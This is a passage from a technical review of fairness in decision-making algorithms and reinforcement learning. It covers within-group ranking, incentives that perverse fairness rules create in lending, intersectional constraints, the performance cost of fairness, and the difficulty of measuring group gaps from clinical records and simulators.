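for a small tolerance δ. A fairness rule can then raise some members of a group or lower some, but it can hardly do both in the same group. For programs that produce scores, they measure the share of pairs within a group that both programs rank in the same order.

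In one test, a program predicted who has a high income. A rule that made favourable predictions about equally common in both groups changed 350 predictions from no to yes in the disadvantaged group, as intended, but also changed 13 from yes to no. In the advantaged group, 945 people lost a favourable prediction, as intended, but 86 gained one. Adding a constraint against unintended changes reduced them from 99 to 46 across both groups, and accuracy stayed at about 84%.

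In the COMPAS data the disruption was much greater. A rule that brought the groups' average scores close together kept only about 56% of same-group pairs in their original order. An order constraint raised that share to 72% for a simple linear program, but only to 62% for a neural network.

Preserving order does not necessarily reduce inequality. When the returns of A1 and A2 change from 9 and 7 QALYs to 10 and 4, A1 stays ahead, but A2 loses 3 QALYs and the gap between them widens. Preserving order can also carry over bias from the original program. If that program underrated older women compared with younger ones, a policy that kept its ranking would do the same. Kim and colleagues assume that the training data contain no historical bias among members of the same group, but they accept that this assumption needs more debate.

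### When the least suitable people are chosen

Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, use a stricter definition, which requires a decision-maker to select the members of each group with the highest estimated chances of success. They show that some rules for fairness between groups can give a decision-maker an incentive to select the members least likely to succeed instead.

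In the example, a bank gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, so without a fairness rule it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 30%. One group is ten times the size of the other, and its members have a lower average chance of repaying, 39% against 60%. The fairness rule requires borrowers in both groups to repay at the same rate, but at the 30% threshold the rate is 51% in the large group and 63% in the small one.

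The bank could equalise these repayment rates by being much stricter with the large group, but it would lose many profitable customers. It makes more money by choosing worse borrowers from the small group. The most profitable rule that satisfies the requirement is to lend to members of the large group whose chance of repaying is above 37%, and to members of the small group whose chance is *below* 84%. Borrowers in both groups then repay 56% of the time. The bank refuses the most reliable applicants in the small group and lends to some who will almost certainly default. If the two groups were the same size, the bank would profit most from minimum thresholds of 44% and 8%.

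A stronger rule, sufficiency, also requires rejected applicants to have the same average chance of repaying in every group. Baumann and colleagues prove that the most profitable way to satisfy this rule, if one exists, violates the order of suitability in every group but one. For example, the bank might have to choose at random which good applicants to refuse.

Equal acceptance rates and equality of opportunity do not create this incentive. Under either rule, the decision-maker does best with a minimum threshold for each group, which preserves the ranking of people within the group. But a program that is not allowed to use the protected attribute cannot set separate thresholds, so it has to equalise the rates by changing how it weighs other characteristics. This can change the ranking of people within the same group.

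Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, treats the lending result as a tension between group fairness and individual fairness, and questions whether fairness constraints that leave some subgroups much worse off are appropriate. All of this work on order concerns one-off decisions. In a sequence, a person the policy turns down may have another chance later, and each decision can change who is most suitable next time. The conflict between fairness to groups and fairness to their members may therefore be different in sequential decisions, as the conflict between fairness and utility is for Jabbari and Wang, but their result does not establish that.

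### Group and individual fairness over time

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) tracks both group and individual fairness as a program makes a series of decisions. It adds feedback to the Markov decision process (MDP), such as whether an action turned out to be right. Feedback can be late or missing. For example, a company learns how well an applicant works only some time after hiring her, and it never learns this about the applicants it rejects. The program records states, actions, rewards and feedback, and calculates fairness over a window of recent decisions. Each fairness measure is 0 if the policy is perfectly fair and negative otherwise. One group measure compares the hiring rates of men and women, and four others compare how often decisions are right or wrong in each group. For individuals, a pairwise measure compares the policy's action probabilities for every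 pair of people, and a consistency measure compares each person's decision with those for the five people most like her. The learning algorithm looks for a range of policies, none of which is worse than another on every goal. The people responsible then choose among them, so the designer does not have to decide in advance how much each goal matters.

Two simulations tested this. In the hiring simulation, the policy builds a team of 100 from up to 1,000 applicants, who are based on Belgian population statistics and appear one at a time. In the fraud simulation, the policy decides which of up to 1,000 card transactions in a week to check, and it should treat customers from two continents alike.

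Hiring policies trained only for performance came close to perfect fairness on all five group measures but scored lower on both individual ones. Men and women did about equally well as groups, yet similar applicants could get different decisions. In the fraud simulation, training a policy on a group measure improved consistency in some runs but not others. The paper concludes that neither kind of fairness necessarily implies the other. The opposite happens in the example of racial groups X and Y, where people at the same risk do equally well whatever their race but the group averages differ by 7.2 QALYs.

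The two individual measures also conflicted with each other, and the formula for the pairwise measure may help explain why. Apart from a constant, it is the average over all pairs of

d(i, j) − D(i, j)

where d depends on how alike persons i and j are, and D is the difference in how the policy treats them. A policy has no control over how alike two applicants are, so it can raise its score only by reducing D for everyone, including pairs with nothing in common. The individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues does not demand this, because it allows very different people to get different treatment. The definition of d is also inconsistent. In two of the three versions that the researchers tried, d is 1 for identical people, and in the other it is 0. That version gave very different results in the fraud simulation. The consistency measure is therefore better evidence about individual fairness.

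Longer windows improved the group measures in the fraud simulation, which the researchers attribute to the policy having more time to correct earlier unfairness. But a correction may not help the people who were treated unfairly. If a company rejects too many women in March and hires extra women in June, its hiring rates for men and women can be equal over the whole period even if it never hires the women it rejected in March. An individual measure that covers both months could detect that similar applicants were treated differently in March and June.

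### Fair to each attribute but not to combinations

The group measures in the hiring simulation compare only men with women, so they do not measure how a policy treats foreign women. In one version of the simulation, foreign women were 5% of applicants. Suppose a policy hires 20 of 100 applicants from that population as follows.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian | 7 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 16 of 80 |
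| Foreign | 4 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 20 |
| All | 11 of 55 | 9 of 45 | 20 of 100 |

The hiring rate is exactly 20% for men, women, Belgians and foreigners, yet no foreign woman gets a job.

The same problem can occur with returns. Suppose Black women and White men average 6 QALYs, Black men and White women average 8, and the four groups are the same size. Both races and both sexes then average 7, so a designer who checks race and sex separately would find no gap.

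Speicher and colleagues prove that combining attributes to form smaller groups never reduces the between-group part of their index. In the COMPAS data, that part's share of the total grew as they combined sex, race and age, and it would reach 100% if every person were a separate group. But the index gives little weight to small groups, so protecting them requires a separate condition. If 1% of people average 4 QALYs and everyone else gets 8, the index is about 0.001, less than a tenth of its value in the four-person example.

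The number of conditions grows quickly. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d combinations, which is 1,024 for ten attributes and more than a million for twenty. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* offers a way to handle them all. It requires a minimum reward α for every group rather than equality. Each state stands for a person or a place with certain attributes, and group g gets

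V_g = E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) g(sₜ) ]

where r is the reward and g(s) is 1 if state s belongs to the group and 0 if it does not. The same reward can count for several overlapping groups.

### A game between a learner and a regulator

The method sets up a game between two algorithms, a learner and a regulator. The learner looks for the policy that maximises

V_total + Σ_g λ_g (V_g − α)

where V_total is the total reward and λ_g is a penalty weight for group g. The regulator sets the weights. If every group has its minimum, all the weights are zero. Otherwise the regulator puts the largest weight it is allowed on the group that is furthest below the minimum.

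In the paper's experiment, the largest weight is 25. While a group has that weight, a reward of 0.1 in one of its states counts as 0.1 + 25 × 0.1 = 2.6 for the learner, so the next policy will tend to visit those states more often. If another group then falls short, the weight moves to that group. In the tested version, each side responds to the average of the other's past choices. The result is a mixture of the policies from all the rounds, and a user draws one of them at random.

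A separate optimisation procedure finds the group furthest below the minimum, so the regulator does not have to examine a million groups one by one. The bound on running time depends on the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from ten attributes to twenty multiplies the number of groups by about a thousand but only doubles that logarithm.

For problems with few enough states to list, the paper proves that, with high probability, the game reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. The result extends to larger problems if the groups are combinations of attributes, such as "Black and female and over 65", and if the learner can solve ordinary reinforcement learning problems. The simpler version in the experiment is only guaranteed to reach an equilibrium eventually, which could take exponentially long in the worst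 case.

The experiment was an easy test of the method. An agent moved around a small network whose locations were divided into three groups by their number of connections. Because no location belonged to more than one group, the experiment did not test the method on overlapping groups, let alone on thousands of them.

Setting the same minimum V_g for every group requires much more per member in a small group, because V_g adds up a group's rewards without dividing by its size. One location was the only member of its group, so the final policy had to visit it far more often than the others. A designer can set a different minimum for each group, but then has to justify each one.

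The main guarantee also applies only to the average over the mixture. Suppose each group's minimum is 4 and the mixture contains two policies with equal probability. One gives group X a reward of 8 and group Y nothing, and the other does the reverse. Both groups average 4, but whichever policy the user draws, one group gets nothing. The paper's fix is to penalise every shortfall without crediting any surplus, so that a good result under one policy cannot cancel a bad one under another. Each group should then get close to its minimum under nearly every policy the user might draw, although rewards may still be unequal among the group's members.

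## What fairness costs in performance

Setting a minimum for every group, like limiting the gap between groups, narrows the choice of policies and can reduce performance. The best policy that meets the requirement may have a lower return than the best policy without it. A program may also take longer to find a good policy, and people are subject to bad policies in the meantime. The loss may be small on average but large for one group. In Chen and Marrero's 2025 hypertension study, the largest penalty lowered the overall return by about 5% but the resilient group's return by 18%.

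According to *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026), studies of resource allocation in 2011 and 2012 measured the return lost to fairness as a "price of fairness". If the best policy earns 10 and the best fair policy earns 9, the price is 10%.

### Why a constraint cannot raise the best return

Let Π be the set of all available policies, F the policies in Π that meet a fairness constraint, and J(π) the average return of policy π. Every policy in F is also in Π. Therefore

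max J(π) over F ≤ max J(π) over Π

A policy chosen with a penalty also cannot outperform the best unpenalised policy, because the program could have chosen the same policy without the penalty.

The argument applies only to the quantity that the program maximises. If two groups share a policy, a constraint can raise one group's return by lowering the other's. In Chen and Marrero's 2026 study, however, each patient has her own policy, so the argument applies to every patient. Boosting raised the return of the worst-off high-risk patient from 17.06 to 19.37 QALYs. If both figures are accurate, the unpenalised program's policy gave her at least 12% less than she could have had.

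A penalty can bring such a gain by making up for scarce data. If each of a patient's 42 simulated histories lasts 30 years and the treatment is random in one year in ten, the histories contain 126 random choices, or six for each of the 21 treatments, spread over every age and state of health.

Sharing information between patients makes mistakes less likely. Suppose treatment A is 0.5 QALYs better than B for a patient, but the program's estimate of the difference has a standard error of 1 QALY. It will wrongly choose B about 31% of the time. If it averages her data with those of three patients who respond exactly as she does, the standard error halves and it chooses B only 16% of the time. A penalty that pulls similar patients' estimates together can have a similar effect. But a designer could also pool the data without a fairness penalty, so the proper baseline for boosting is an unpenalised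 program that pools data. Boosted patients' policies may also have had more training, since boosting follows a full round of unpenalised training.

Chen and Marrero could test these explanations by solving each patient's decision process exactly. The state consists of the patient's age and one of ten health conditions, which makes 610 states for ages 50 to 110. With 21 treatments, there are 12,810 values to calculate. A computer can start at the highest age and work backwards, choosing the best treatment at each age using the values calculated for the next. This takes a fraction of a second per patient. They may have already done much of this work, because they used action values from their model to generate the histories.

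They could then compare each patient's best attainable return with the simulated returns of her unpenalised and boosted policies. If the boosted policy comes closer to the best return, boosting helped the program learn. Any return in their tables above the best attainable one is an estimation error. Repeating the study with thousands of histories per patient would show whether the penalty only makes up for scarce data. If so, its advantage should disappear as the data grow, and the penalty should then only lower returns.

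### Fair choices during learning

Fairness can be expensive even when it leaves the best return unchanged. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017) showed this in an early paper that is also called *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*. Their rule is that a program may favour an action only if its long-term value is higher:

if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then P(a | s) ≥ P(a′ | s)

Here Q* is the action value when every later decision is the best possible, and P(a | s) is the probability that the program chooses a in state s. In the main example, a firm chooses which population of job applicants to target. If two populations are equally valuable to the firm in the long run, it must target them equally often. The rule must hold, with high probability, in every round of learning, because applicants rejected while the firm is still learning lose real jobs.

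Some optimal policy always satisfies this rule, for example one that chooses at random among the best actions, so the rule can reduce performance only by slowing learning. To show how much it can slow learning, Jabbari and colleagues describe a chain of n states with two actions. One action moves the program a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1.

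The program cannot determine the last state's reward until it gets there. If that reward is 0.5, all actions are equally good, and favouring one would be unfair. The program therefore has to choose between actions with equal probability at every step until it happens to move forward n − 1 times in a row. A program without the fairness rule can go straight to the last state.

| States in the chain | Steps by the direct route | Average steps under the fairness rule |
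|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 2,046 |
| 21 | 20 | 2,097,150 |
| 31 | 30 | about 2.1 billion |

With k actions, of which only one leads forward, the time grows roughly as kⁿ. For 21 actions, as in the blood pressure model, a chain of six states would take about 4.3 million steps. Ordinary algorithms can learn a nearly optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in n, often by trying uncertain actions first in case they turn out well, which the rule forbids.

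Jabbari and colleagues tried relaxing the rule in two ways. One was to let a program choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one, which does not help much. If the probabilities may differ by 10 percentage points, the program can move forward 55% of the time, but crossing a chain of 21 states still takes about 346,000 steps.

The more useful relaxation lets the program favour one action over another as long as the first action's value is no more than a tolerance α below the second's. If discounting makes the largest possible difference in value between two actions smaller than α, the program can favour either before it knows which is better.

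Their algorithm for this version, Fair-E³, acts at random in states it has rarely visited. Once it has enough data about a state, it chooses only among actions whose estimated value is close to the best. If it has a good chance of reaching an unfamiliar state soon, it uses these actions to head for one. Otherwise, it uses them to collect as much reward as it can.

Fair-E³ learns in time polynomial in the number of states, but the bound on that time also contains the factor k^(1/(1 − γ)), which grows quickly as the discount factor approaches 1. This factor is about 1,000 with two actions and γ = 0.9, and about 10⁴⁴ with the blood pressure model's 21 actions and γ = 0.97. Jabbari and colleagues prove that any algorithm that meets the relaxed rule needs time exponential in 1/(1 − γ) in the worst case. The relaxation is therefore practical only when the program doesn't have to look far ahead.

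The rule suits hiring better than prescribing. When the actions are groups of applicants, favouring one action means favouring some people over others. In the blood pressure model, the actions are treatments for the same patient, and fairness doesn't require trying a weak drug as often as a strong one. Choosing treatments at random would only harm the patient. The rule would make more sense for a clinic deciding which patient gets a counsellor's time.

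Even for hiring, the rule is a weak form of fairness. A firm can favour population X whenever X is better and toss a coin whenever Y is better, and still comply. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it strengthens their negative result, since even this weak requirement can make learning impractically slow. The algorithm of Satija and colleagues learns much faster because it starts from a policy the designer knows is fair, and because it limits differences in return instead of regulating every choice.

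### The price of fairness in a single round

Other fairness rules lower the best attainable return. Jabbari and Wang calculated how much a bank that lends to two groups can lose, in a model where repaying or defaulting changes a borrower's score. Their constraint limits the difference between the groups' average scores after the bank's decisions. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of profit that the constraint can cost the bank, across all possible populations.

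For a single round of lending, they prove that this loss approaches 100% as the permitted difference approaches zero. An example similar to the one in their proof shows why. Groups A and B are the same size, and scores range from 0 to 100. Everyone in group A has a score of 51 and is certain to repay, while everyone in group B has a score of 50 and repays half the time. When a borrower repays, the bank gains 1 and the borrower's score rises by 40 points. When a borrower defaults, the bank loses 1 and the score falls by 40 points.

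Loans to B earn nothing on average and leave B's average score unchanged, so the bank's profit comes entirely from A. But each loan to a member of A raises the borrower's score, which widens the gap between the two groups' averages. If the averages may differ by at most 5 points, the bank can lend to only 10% of A, because 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 5. It loses 90% of its profit and refuses nine in ten members of A loans that they would have repaid, without making anyone in B better off.

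Jabbari and Wang also prove that the price can be close to 100% when the two groups are almost identical. In their construction, only a small share of each group differs, and the rest are people no sensible bank would lend to. But the result requires a tolerance much smaller than the difference between the groups. The most profitable policy treats people with the same score alike, so if the groups' score distributions differ for only 1% of people, their averages after lending can differ by at most 1 point out of 100, and a tolerance of 1 point costs nothing. In the example above, if only 1% of each group were creditworthy, the tolerance would have to be 0.05 points for the price to be 90%.

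The price of fairness is lower under some conditions, such as when enough members of B are profitable borrowers and lending to them closes most of the gap. But even under the most favourable version of these conditions, the proven upper bound is about 88%.

### The price over many rounds

A bank that lends repeatedly can recover its early losses. Jabbari and Wang study a policy that lends to everyone whose score should rise on average as a result, even if the loan loses money at first, and stops lending to those who default. Over time most borrowers reach the highest score and become profitable.

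The early loss is roughly fixed, so it shrinks as a share of the total. Suppose everyone reaches the top after 10 rounds, a repaid loan earns 2 and a default costs 2. By the argument in the proof, this share is then at most 30% over 100 rounds and 3% over 1,000. As the number of rounds grows without limit, the share is at most proportional to the chance that a borrower fails. The gap between the groups also shrinks, although people who never get a loan stay where they are.

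The theorem has demanding conditions. Anyone who receives a loan must have a very small chance of defaulting, and each repayment must reduce that chance by at least two thirds. With scores from 0 to 100, the limit on that chance could easily be 1%. A bank that gains as much from a repayment as it loses from a default would profit immediately from lending to all such people, so it would have nobody to invest in at a loss. The tolerance must also be large enough to cover the gap that remains among people who never get loans.

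A second theorem drops these limits on defaults and reduces the long-run performance loss to zero, but it assumes each person can try many times before their score changes. Over 100 rounds, with a gain of 2 points for success and a loss of 10 for failure, each person would need at least 277 attempts per round, which few lenders or doctors could offer.

Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds and reported that the investment policy reduced unfairness and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit and two policies with fairness constraints. The simulation did not meet all the conditions of the theorems, which would suggest that the result is robust, but the parameters in the appendix are inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The bank gains 2 if a loan is repaid and loses 2 if it is not, while the borrower's score rises by 2 points or falls by 14. A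 loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying is therefore profitable but lowers her score by 2.8 points on average, yet the paper says that all its instances rule out such loans. Until someone resolves this, the simulation is weak evidence that investment recovers its cost.

### When the fairer policy is also more profitable

Valdrighi and colleagues found that a bank can earn more from a fairer policy after its loans have changed people's scores. Suppose the bank gains 1 from a repayment and loses 5 from a default. On average, it breaks even on an applicant with a 5/6 chance of repaying. If repaying raises her chance to 90%, her next loan earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If she defaults, the bank can refuse her next time. The first loan is therefore worth 5/6 × 0.4, or about 0.33, in future profit.

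A bank that looks only at existing data misses this gain. If a fairness requirement leads it to accept more applicants near the break-even point, its profit can rise. This is consistent with the proof that constraints cannot raise the best return, because the bank had optimised for a population that its own decisions then changed. If it had known how loans affect scores, it could have chosen the same policy for profit alone.

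Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with American credit scores, using a Rawlsian requirement to improve the worse-off group's result. They gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1 and looked for weights that were too small, meaning that a larger weight would have helped the bank or the worse-off group without hurting the other. A default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points. The lending threshold for Black applicants was about 655 with no weight on fairness.

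| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that are too small | Threshold for Black applicants at the smallest adequate weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | below 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | below 0.27 | 550 |

The threshold for white applicants did not change, but under an egalitarian requirement, which penalises the gap itself, it rose from about 600 to 700 when the weight on fairness was near 0.4. White applicants were 88% of the population, so the bank lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, and it did best with no weight on fairness.

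A rise in measured performance can also come from harm. In another test, scores could fall after a default but never rise, and the bank's goal was to classify applicants accurately. Giving more weight to fairness led the bank to accept more Black applicants who were likely to default. These applicants became less creditworthy as their scores fell, so the bank could more easily reject them correctly in the next round, and its accuracy improved. The fairer policies brought no improvement when performance was measured by profit instead.

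### A minimum reward for every group

In the network experiment of *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, the total reward fell as the minimum required for every group rose. The locations are split into three groups, where each step earns 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Without a minimum, the agent goes to a location in the 0.3 group and stays there.

These rewards almost directly determine how much a minimum reduces performance. To give the poorest group an average of 0.04 per step, the agent has to spend 40% of its time there. The middle group needs another 20%, which leaves 40% for the richest. The table extends this calculation to other minimums, ignoring travel time.

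| Minimum average reward per group | Time in poorest, middle and richest group | Total reward per step | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.300 | 0% |
| 0.020 | 20%, 10%, 70% | 0.250 | 17% |
| 0.040 | 40%, 20%, 40% | 0.200 | 33% |
| 0.055 | 55%, 27%, 18% | 0.164 | 45% |

The last row shows the highest minimum reward that all three groups can reach. At that minimum, their rewards are equal, as they eventually became in the experiment.

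### What makes the cost large or small

In the network, the agent can be in only one place at a time, so each step it spends in the poorest group earns 0.1 but gives up the 0.3 it could have earned elsewhere. If all locations gave the same reward, requiring a minimum amount of time in each group would not reduce the total. A clinic with too few counsellors faces a similar choice, and how much total benefit it loses by sharing their time depends on how much more one group benefits from an hour than another.

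Blood pressure drugs are not scarce, so the best group-specific policies already give every group its highest attainable return, and a minimum or a maximin rule costs nothing. Return parity can still be expensive. Let M_A and M_B be the highest average returns that groups A and B can attain, with A ahead by more than the tolerance ε. Since B cannot rise above M_B, the policy has to hold A down. The average return across the population then falls by

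w_A (M_A − M_B − ε)

where w_A is A's share of the population. If the groups are the same size, their highest returns are 8 and 6 QALYs and ε is 0.5, the average falls from 7 to 6.25, a price of 11%. Each member of A loses 1.5 QALYs and B gains nothing. The cost depends entirely on how far apart the groups' best prospects are, which reflects differences in their starting health and in how they respond to treatment.

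Allowing separate policies for each group can only help the decision-maker meet a given limit on the gap in returns, because it adds options. But it can make the price of fairness look higher. Suppose the best shared policy averages 7 QALYs and the best fair shared policy 6.8, while the best separate policies average 8 and the best fair separate policies 7.5. The price is about 3% with a shared policy and 6% with separate ones, yet people do better on average under the fair separate policies. A price of fairness is therefore hard to interpret without the returns used to calculate it. Jabbari and Wang's results and those of Valdrighi and colleagues assume that the lender can set a different threshold for each group, which the law may forbid.

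The time horizon matters most when fairness requires an early loss for a later gain. Jabbari and Wang count every round equally, so the early loss eventually becomes negligible, but this is not true with discounting. At the blood pressure model's discount factor of 0.97, the first ten years carry 26% of the total weight even if the policy runs forever. A patient also has only one lifetime to recover an early loss, while a bank can recover it from later customers.

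## Whether fairness can be measured from records, simulations and trials

To calculate how much return is lost by making a policy fair, a researcher needs to know how well each group would do under that policy. Most such figures come from simulators or old records, not from people subject to the policy. A researcher can run a policy in a simulator as often as she likes and measure each group's return very precisely, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the simulator models each group. If the simulator assumes that a drug works equally well for everyone, experiments in it can't reveal a gap caused by the drug working less well for some people. Records describe real patients, but off-policy evaluation needs many records, and few are available for small groups.

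### Too few matching histories

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions for each patient, and doctors chose the treatment it recommends with probability 0.7 each time. The chance that a whole history matches the policy is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. About 56 histories match in a group of 2,000 patients, but only about 6 match in a group of 200. If the policy never randomises, importance sampling gives the other histories a weight of zero, so each group's estimate depends only on its few matching histories.

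With a survival rate of 70%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points in the large group and 19 in the small one, so a 95% confidence interval for the gap between the groups extends about 40 points in each direction. The estimated gap could be zero when the true gap is 30 points, which is why Zhao warns that "a noisy parity result is not evidence of equal effect".

Small differences in past care make this worse. If doctors had a 0.6 probability of agreeing with the policy in the small group, only about one of that group's 200 histories would match. Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, cite research in which severely ill women were less likely than men to receive advanced life support, such as mechanical ventilation. They propose training a program to imitate the care that one group received, applying it to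 patients in another group and comparing its choices with the care those patients got. An evaluator could use the same comparison to find where doctors' agreement with a new policy is likely to differ by group.

Researchers describe the shortage with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using the records of 44,894 Korean patients. Each patient had only two decisions, yet the effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. A group with a tenth of the patients would contribute about nine of those 94.

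Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model on all the recorded transitions to estimate the new policy's action values. This avoids extreme weights, but if a small group has few records of a treatment, a model shared by all groups fills the gaps with outcomes from the other groups. The small group's estimate then looks stable, and the groups may look more alike than they are.

### Rankings that change with the measure

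Even for a whole population, the choice of estimator can determine which policy looks best. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran 17,550 evaluations on hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared ten policies on nine measures, across 13 sets of patients, three reward designs and five random seeds. The policies set doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Some were deliberately naive, such as one that gave everyone the maximum dose.

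The table shows two estimates for six of the policies under one reward design. Higher values are better, and the clinicians' actual average was −4.39. Conservative Q-learning is designed to underestimate the value of treatments that are rare in the records.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum dose for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
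| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

Giving everyone the maximum dose ranks ninth of the ten policies by importance sampling but second by the doubly robust estimate. Random dosing appears to beat the clinicians by both estimates. Even withholding all drugs beats them by the doubly robust estimate, which suggests that this estimator is very inaccurate. Luo and colleagues recommend including naive policies like these in every study, because a measure that ranks random dosing above doctors is unlikely to be reliable. The top-ranked policy also varied with the reward design.

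The estimates disagreed just as badly within subgroups. Among patients whose risk of death fell quickly but erratically, the maximum dose was the worst of the ten policies by importance sampling and the best by the doubly robust estimate.

None of the subgroups was defined by race or sex. Luo and colleagues grouped patients by how their risk score changed over time, which depends partly on treatment. A new policy could therefore move patients from one subgroup to another, so the subgroups would be a poor basis for judging fairness. Grouping patients by their condition at the start, which the researchers suggest for future work, would avoid this.

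Estimates of a policy's value from patient records can still be unreliable. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) evaluates policies on 500 sepsis patients whose records were not used in training. One estimator gave a random policy a positive value, while another gave it a negative value. The effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from the clinicians' behaviour.

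Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that other researchers built from hospital records so that anyone can compare sepsis policies exactly. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations. Only 2,238 of these occur more than 20 times in the records, so the simulator relies on assumptions about what happens after the other 87%. If a rarely recorded treatment works like the average of the common ones, 78.0% of simulated patients survive under random treatment and 78.2% under the clinicians' policy. If a rarely recorded treatment is always fatal, the figures are 0.8% and 41.6%.

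Alif and colleagues propose reporting an interval for each policy. The fatal assumption gives the lower end, and the averaging assumption gives the upper end as long as rare treatments have no hidden benefit. One policy counts as better only if its lower end is above the other's upper end. This rule settles 46.3% of the comparisons where the invented outcomes matter, but only 6.6% without the assumption about hidden benefits. In a different simulator with known dynamics, all 152,237 comparisons that the rule settled were correct. When the researchers had to estimate the common treatments' effects from records, about one in ten of the settled comparisons were wrong.

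The same approach could bound a gap between groups. If the records give an interval of 7.5 to 8 QALYs for group A's return and 5.5 to 8.5 for group B's, A could be ahead by as much as 2.5 QALYs or behind by as much as 1. Smaller groups would tend to have wider intervals. If doctors gave a treatment 100 times in some state, the combined records pass the threshold of 20, but a group with a tenth of the patients would have only about 10 of those records.

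### Confounding and unequal records

Even a large sample can mislead if the records omit something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose half of the men and half of the women in a hospital are severely ill. A drug raises survival from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 50% to 60% in severe ones. Doctors give it to half of the men whatever their condition, but only to the severely ill women. If the records don't include severity, they show only that 75% of treated men and 60% of treated women survived. An evaluator would conclude that if everyone got the drug, women's survival rate would be 15 points lower than men's, when both would actually be 75%.

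Severity can distort comparisons between a policy and doctors even when the records include it. Rhee's reward was based on patients' disability three months after their stroke, which depends heavily on the stroke's severity. With an added penalty for early deterioration, the learned policy appeared to beat doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), equivalent to about 0.06 of a point on a 0-to-6 disability scale. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information that excluded treatment, and subtracted the predictions from the rewards. The advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.291). The subtraction may also remove some real benefit, but Rhee estimates this loss at about a quarter, too little to explain the three-quarters drop in the advantage.

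A similar adjustment could keep an evaluator from blaming the policy for a gap between groups that reflects more severe strokes in group B. But it could also make the comparison misleading. If B's patients did badly in the past because of poor care, the model would predict bad outcomes for them, and the adjustment would subtract the harm done by that care along with the effect of severity.

Groups can also differ in how completely the records describe them. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) compares returns by age, sex and race, and counts patients of unknown sex as male. Male patients had significantly worse returns than female patients. It is unclear how much this coding contributed to the gap, but it could create one by itself. If 100 men and 100 women both average −0.15 and 50 patients of unknown sex average −0.30,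 the figure for "men" becomes −0.20.

Missing measurements can have a similar effect. Zhao points out that they may reflect how much attention clinicians gave a patient, and that filling them in can erase this information or create an artificial history. If nurses check group B's blood pressure less often and the program carries the last reading forward, B's patients will look more stable than they are.

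### Safety thresholds for each group

In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to build fairness into a policy for health workers who support Medicaid patients. Each week the workers decide whom to contact, how to contact them and when to follow up. The reward is negative after an adverse event, such as an emergency, and zero otherwise.

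The method estimates the risk of harm in each state, then sets a risk threshold for each group. States below the threshold count as safe. In one version, about the same share of states counts as safe in every group, for example 87.5% to 88.1% across racial groups. In the other, each group's threshold is as high as possible while keeping the rate of harm in its safe states within a cap. A simple classifier then learns which actions the workers took in the safe states and serves as the policy.

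Because the policy mostly imitates existing practice, its estimated value (−0.165941) is almost the same as that of a policy that imitates the workers in all states (−0.165938). A doubly robust estimate of the new policy's value is −0.157 (95% confidence interval −0.171 to −0.144). Basu and colleagues attribute the similarity of the first two values to rare harms and a deliberately simple evaluation model, and warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

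The cap on harm hardly constrained anything. It was about 3.1%, 2 percentage points above the harm rate of about 1.1% in the states that a common threshold labels safe. Even with more than 99% of states labelled safe, no racial group had a harm rate above 1.8%.

The table gives the doubly robust estimates by race.

| Group | Patients | Estimated value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
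| Asian | 99 | −0.156 | −0.224 to −0.103 |
| Black | 430 | −0.123 | −0.153 to −0.095 |
| Hispanic | 111 | −0.199 | −0.273 to −0.130 |
| Other | 647 | −0.206 | −0.235 to −0.180 |
| White | 713 | −0.127 | −0.151 to −0.107 |

Estimated harm is about 60% higher for patients in the "Other" group than for White patients. The interval for "Other" does not overlap with the one for White or Black patients, although Basu and colleagues write that the estimates overlap across groups. The study's p-values, all 0.95 or more, come from comparing two fairness methods within each group, so they are not evidence about this gap. Labelling the same share of states as safe in every group evidently did not equalise outcomes. The intervals for the smallest groups are too wide to show much. The interval for Asian patients is nearly three times as wide as that for White patients.

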